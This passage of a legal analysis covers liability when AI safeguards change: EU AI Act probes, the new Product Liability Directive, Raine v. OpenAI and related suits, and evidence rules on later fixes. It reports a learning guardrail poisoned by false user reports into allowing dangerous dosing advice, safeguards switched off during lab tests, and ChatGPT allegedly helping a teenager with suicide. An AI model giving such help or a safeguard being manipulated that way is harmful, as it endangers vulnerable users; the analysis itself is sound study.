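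The question about changed practices is especially relevant to safeguards, because the Commission can judge whether a company's new controls address the cause of an incident only if it knows which controls were in force before. Anthropic's transcripts and replays provide much of that evidence for its own incidents.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models were being tested and the Act exempts research, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count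 as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubted that the Act reaches that far. If those experts are right, the Commission might be able to hold a company accountable for weakening a safeguard in a product but not for switching it off in a test, even when the test harms outsiders.

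## Who is liable for harm after a safeguard has changed

Someone injured by a weakened safeguard normally has to sue for compensation, because a fine under the EU AI Act does not provide any. A court then decides which company pays. New EU rules for these lawsuits take effect on 9 December 2026.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The law firm Covington (2025) expects it to lead to more claims.

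The directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December. Many seem likely to be late. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In central and south-eastern Europe, progress is uneven and procedures will probably differ between countries, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

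Products sold before the new directive's start date stay under the 1985 directive. It is therefore unclear which directive covers an assistant that went on sale in 2025 and gets a new guardrail in 2027. Under the new directive, a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period for bringing claims, which suggests that a large enough change creates a new product. However, the directive does not expressly apply that reasoning to products sold before its start date.

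Software now counts as a product, including software that a business gives away. The exemption for free and open-source software applies only outside commercial activity, so a company that releases a free guardrail as part of its business may not qualify.

A chatbot company could also compare bad medical advice to a mistake in a book, since the directive's recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. The injured person could reply that the defect is in the software that wrote the advice and the guardrail that failed to block it, and the question remains unsettled.

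The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. It does not cover a refused refund or a missed job. An applicant delayed by a faulty hiring guardrail would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as a guardrail is, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. One missed message would not automatically make a guardrail defective, because nobody can expect it to catch everything.

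### "The system changed itself"

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This would be a strong defence for the maker of a self-updating safeguard. In the earlier medicine example, the guardrail the company tested before release blocked the dangerous advice, and only version 42 let it through.

Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes a change, consents to one or is able to supply updates. A company that runs a guardrail on its own computers can supply updates, so it cannot escape liability by arguing that the system changed itself. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also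 remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

The answer is less certain for a guardrail that customers download. Its developer can publish a new version but can't make anyone install it. The developer has arguably kept control, because the definition of control refers to supplying updates, not installing them.

A company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in its control. This defence depends on what anyone could have known, not on whether the company looked, so it fails if a test on stored cases would have exposed the harmful rule. Member states may keep existing laws that rule out this defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product.

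### Four defendants

Suppose a customer in the EU follows the assistant's advice about travel-sickness medicine and ends up in hospital. The ride-hailing company put its own name on the assistant, so it is the manufacturer and the most obvious defendant, though there may be others.

| Defendant | When it is liable | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | The model was defective and made the assistant defective | The defect came from how the ride-hailing company designed the assistant |
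| Guardrail vendor | The guardrail was defective and made the assistant defective | No guardrail catches everything, and this one worked as well as people could expect |
| Deployer that loosened a setting | It sells the assistant as its own, or substantially modified someone else's outside that firm's control | The manufacturer authorised the setting |
| Company whose safeguard learned a harmful rule | The learned rule made the assistant unsafe | The rule did not cause the injury |

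The developer's liability depends on what changed. If it updated a hosted model and the new version refused fewer dangerous requests, the developer is liable in much the same way as any other manufacturer that released a bad update. If the model stayed the same but the ride-hailing company removed a medical filter that the developer had told it to use, the developer has a good defence.

If a guardrail vendor pushes out a bad update, the ride-hailing company is still liable. The update was within the company's control because it had agreed to automatic updates. The customer can claim the full amount from either firm.

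The ride-hailing company is already the manufacturer, so it makes little difference whether an employee, a vendor or a program weakened the guardrail. But suppose a small taxi firm rents a finished assistant that carries the vendor's name, then loosens a setting. The taxi firm counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the assistant outside the vendor's control and then makes it available or puts it into service.

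If the taxi firm uses a slider in the vendor's menu, the vendor has probably authorised the change and remains liable. The customer may still be able to sue the taxi firm for negligence under national law. If the firm instead finds a way to switch off the guardrail entirely, it may well count as a manufacturer.

Where safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the directive uses much the same test as the *Blue Guide*, under which a change is substantial if it was unforeseen and adds or alters a risk. Because vendors are liable for the settings they authorise, they have a financial reason to offer only those they have tested.

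In the last case, customers keep reporting the assistant's refusals to discuss doses as mistakes. A program like LiSA turns the reports into a rule that allows such answers, and the guardrail lets the dangerous advice through. Under Article 13, the actions of third parties, here the customers who sent the reports, do not reduce the company's liability to the injured person. A court could reduce the award if the injured customer had knowingly sent false reports. The company would struggle to argue that nobody could have known of the danger, since Kim and colleagues tested LiSA with deliberately wrong reports.

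### Evidence that only the company has

The injured customer has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the company holds the logs and the old versions of the safeguard. If the customer shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, and can require it to present that evidence in an understandable form.

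If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that has deleted version 42 could reply that it has nothing to disclose. But the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the customer shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for instance because the technology is complex. The company may rebut any of these presumptions, but it has little evidence to do so without version 42.

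A court can also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. If the customer establishes a defect and the injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

People have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Claims generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, so a company that deletes them after that may have to defend a lawsuit without them.

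### Raine v. OpenAI

The clearest US dispute over a changed safety policy concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August and amended the complaint in October to allege that the company had weakened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025).

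Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers wrote, quotes three versions of OpenAI's written rules.

| Date | OpenAI's rule, as the complaint quotes it |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
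| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm is missing from the list of disallowed content and appears under "Take extra care in risky situations"; ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |

The family alleges that OpenAI made these changes to keep people using ChatGPT, and that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that the rules were contradictory, because ChatGPT had to keep the conversation going without encouraging self-harm.

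The wording changed, but the family still has to prove what effect that had. The family reads the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the quoted definition is narrower. The rules also describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI has acknowledged that training can lag behind the rules, so the family would need evidence of when the model Adam used changed.

The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam practical help with suicide. If so, that help violated the February 2025 rule as well as the older ones. The main failure may then have been in enforcement, and restoring the old wording might not have prevented it.

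OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. Its court filing refers to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", TechSpot reported.

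In February 2026, a judge ordered that Raine and 11 other cases against OpenAI be managed together. OpenAI supported this and the Raine family opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which also paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI was at fault in any of them.

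### Other American cases

In Shamblin v. OpenAI, another of the coordinated cases, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused their 23-year-old son's mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). The upgrade replaced the model itself, so the parents may find it harder to isolate the effect of any one safeguard.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and also allege that some guardrails are easy to get around. Suing over safety claims could suit cases where a safeguard has changed, because a state may be able to show that a claim was misleading without proving which version of a filter injured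 a particular person.

So far, judges have mostly decided which cases may continue. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In an earlier case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

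The Character.AI ruling also matters for companies further up the supply chain. The Tech Justice Law Project, which supports the plaintiffs, says the court kept Google in the case because the family had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the harms. The ruling did not establish that these allegations were true.

### What contracts can shift

Under Article 15 of the directive, no contract can limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person, so the ride-hailing company can't avoid the medicine claim with a sentence in its terms of service. A prominent warning against relying on the assistant for medical advice might still affect how much safety people could expect.

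California has a similar rule for strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. In Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co. (1964), the state's Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not use contractual limits on its liability to defeat an injured buyer's strict liability claim. OpenAI's terms of use may be more useful for arguing that Adam misused ChatGPT than for showing that the family gave up its right to sue.

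Companies have more freedom in sharing the cost among themselves. Suppose a court awards the injured customer €2 million, for which both the ride-hailing company and the guardrail vendor are liable. Their contract caps the vendor's share at €200,000. The customer can still collect the full €2 million from the vendor, which then has to recover €1.8 million from the ride-hailing company. If the ride-hailing company is bankrupt, the vendor bears the loss despite the cap.

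Under a special rule in the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover compensation from that firm. A start-up that makes guardrails would benefit from such an agreement, and the larger company may be better able to test the complete product. The injured customer could still sue the start-up directly.

A buyer could also contractually require its guardrail vendor to keep every version as evidence, with the date of each update, for the ten years in which most claims remain possible.

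### When a safety fix becomes evidence

Suppose the ride-hailing company restores the stricter threshold the day after the customer goes to hospital. The customer's lawyer could argue that this proves the looser one was unsafe and that the company could easily have changed it earlier. If courts accept that argument, a cautious company might delay the fix until after the trial.

Better testing and candid public statements can have the same effect. The Raine complaint cites the system card for GPT-5, a later model. It says GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of requests for self-harm instructions when evaluators asked one question at a time, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. It also cites a blog post in which OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. TechSpot reports that OpenAI still made changes after the lawsuit, including barring ChatGPT from discussing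 suicide with users under 18.

US law partly protects companies that fix a problem. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, nobody can use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the company disputes that.

California protects companies less than federal courts do. Its rule excludes evidence of later fixes from negligence claims, but the state's Supreme Court held in Ault v. International Harvester Co. (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by not improving a product, just to keep the improvement out of evidence. The Raine complaint includes strict liability claims, so evidence of later changes to ChatGPT could be admissible there even if a federal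 court would exclude it. Many courts also distinguish a fix from the investigation behind it, so a company's frank public account of its mistakes may not be protected.

The directive has no equivalent rule of evidence. A court can't find a product defective solely because a better version came out later, but it may consider a recall or another safety intervention by the company. However, a company that controls its software is liable if the lack of an update needed for safety causes an injury. Traditional US product law often requires manufacturers to warn of dangers they discover after a sale, but it generally doesn't require them to upgrade products they have already sold. A chatbot may be different because the company supplies the service again each day.

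A rough calculation shows when delay would be tempting. Let $c$ be the number of lawsuits already pending, and $d$ the increase in the chance of losing each one if the company fixes the fault now. Let $r$ be the number of new injuries a year without the fix, $p$ the chance of losing a lawsuit over each, and $T$ the number of years until trial. If every claim is worth the same amount, delay saves money only when

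$$c\,d > r\,p\,T$$

Suppose a fault injures one person a year, the company would lose half of the new lawsuits, and the trial is two years away. Suppose also that fixing the fault raises the chance of losing each pending lawsuit by 10 percentage points. Waiting until the trial would then lead to one more lost lawsuit on average. With two lawsuits pending, fixing the fault now would add only 0.2 losses on average, so the company should fix it. With 33 pending, it would add 3.3, and a company that cared only about damages would wait. It would also have to consider that a jury may punish it for knowingly leaving people in danger.

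Rules like the federal one reduce $d$, while liability for missing updates increases $p$. A legal system could use both, but US federal courts rely mainly on the federal rule, and the new EU directive relies mainly on liability for missing updates.
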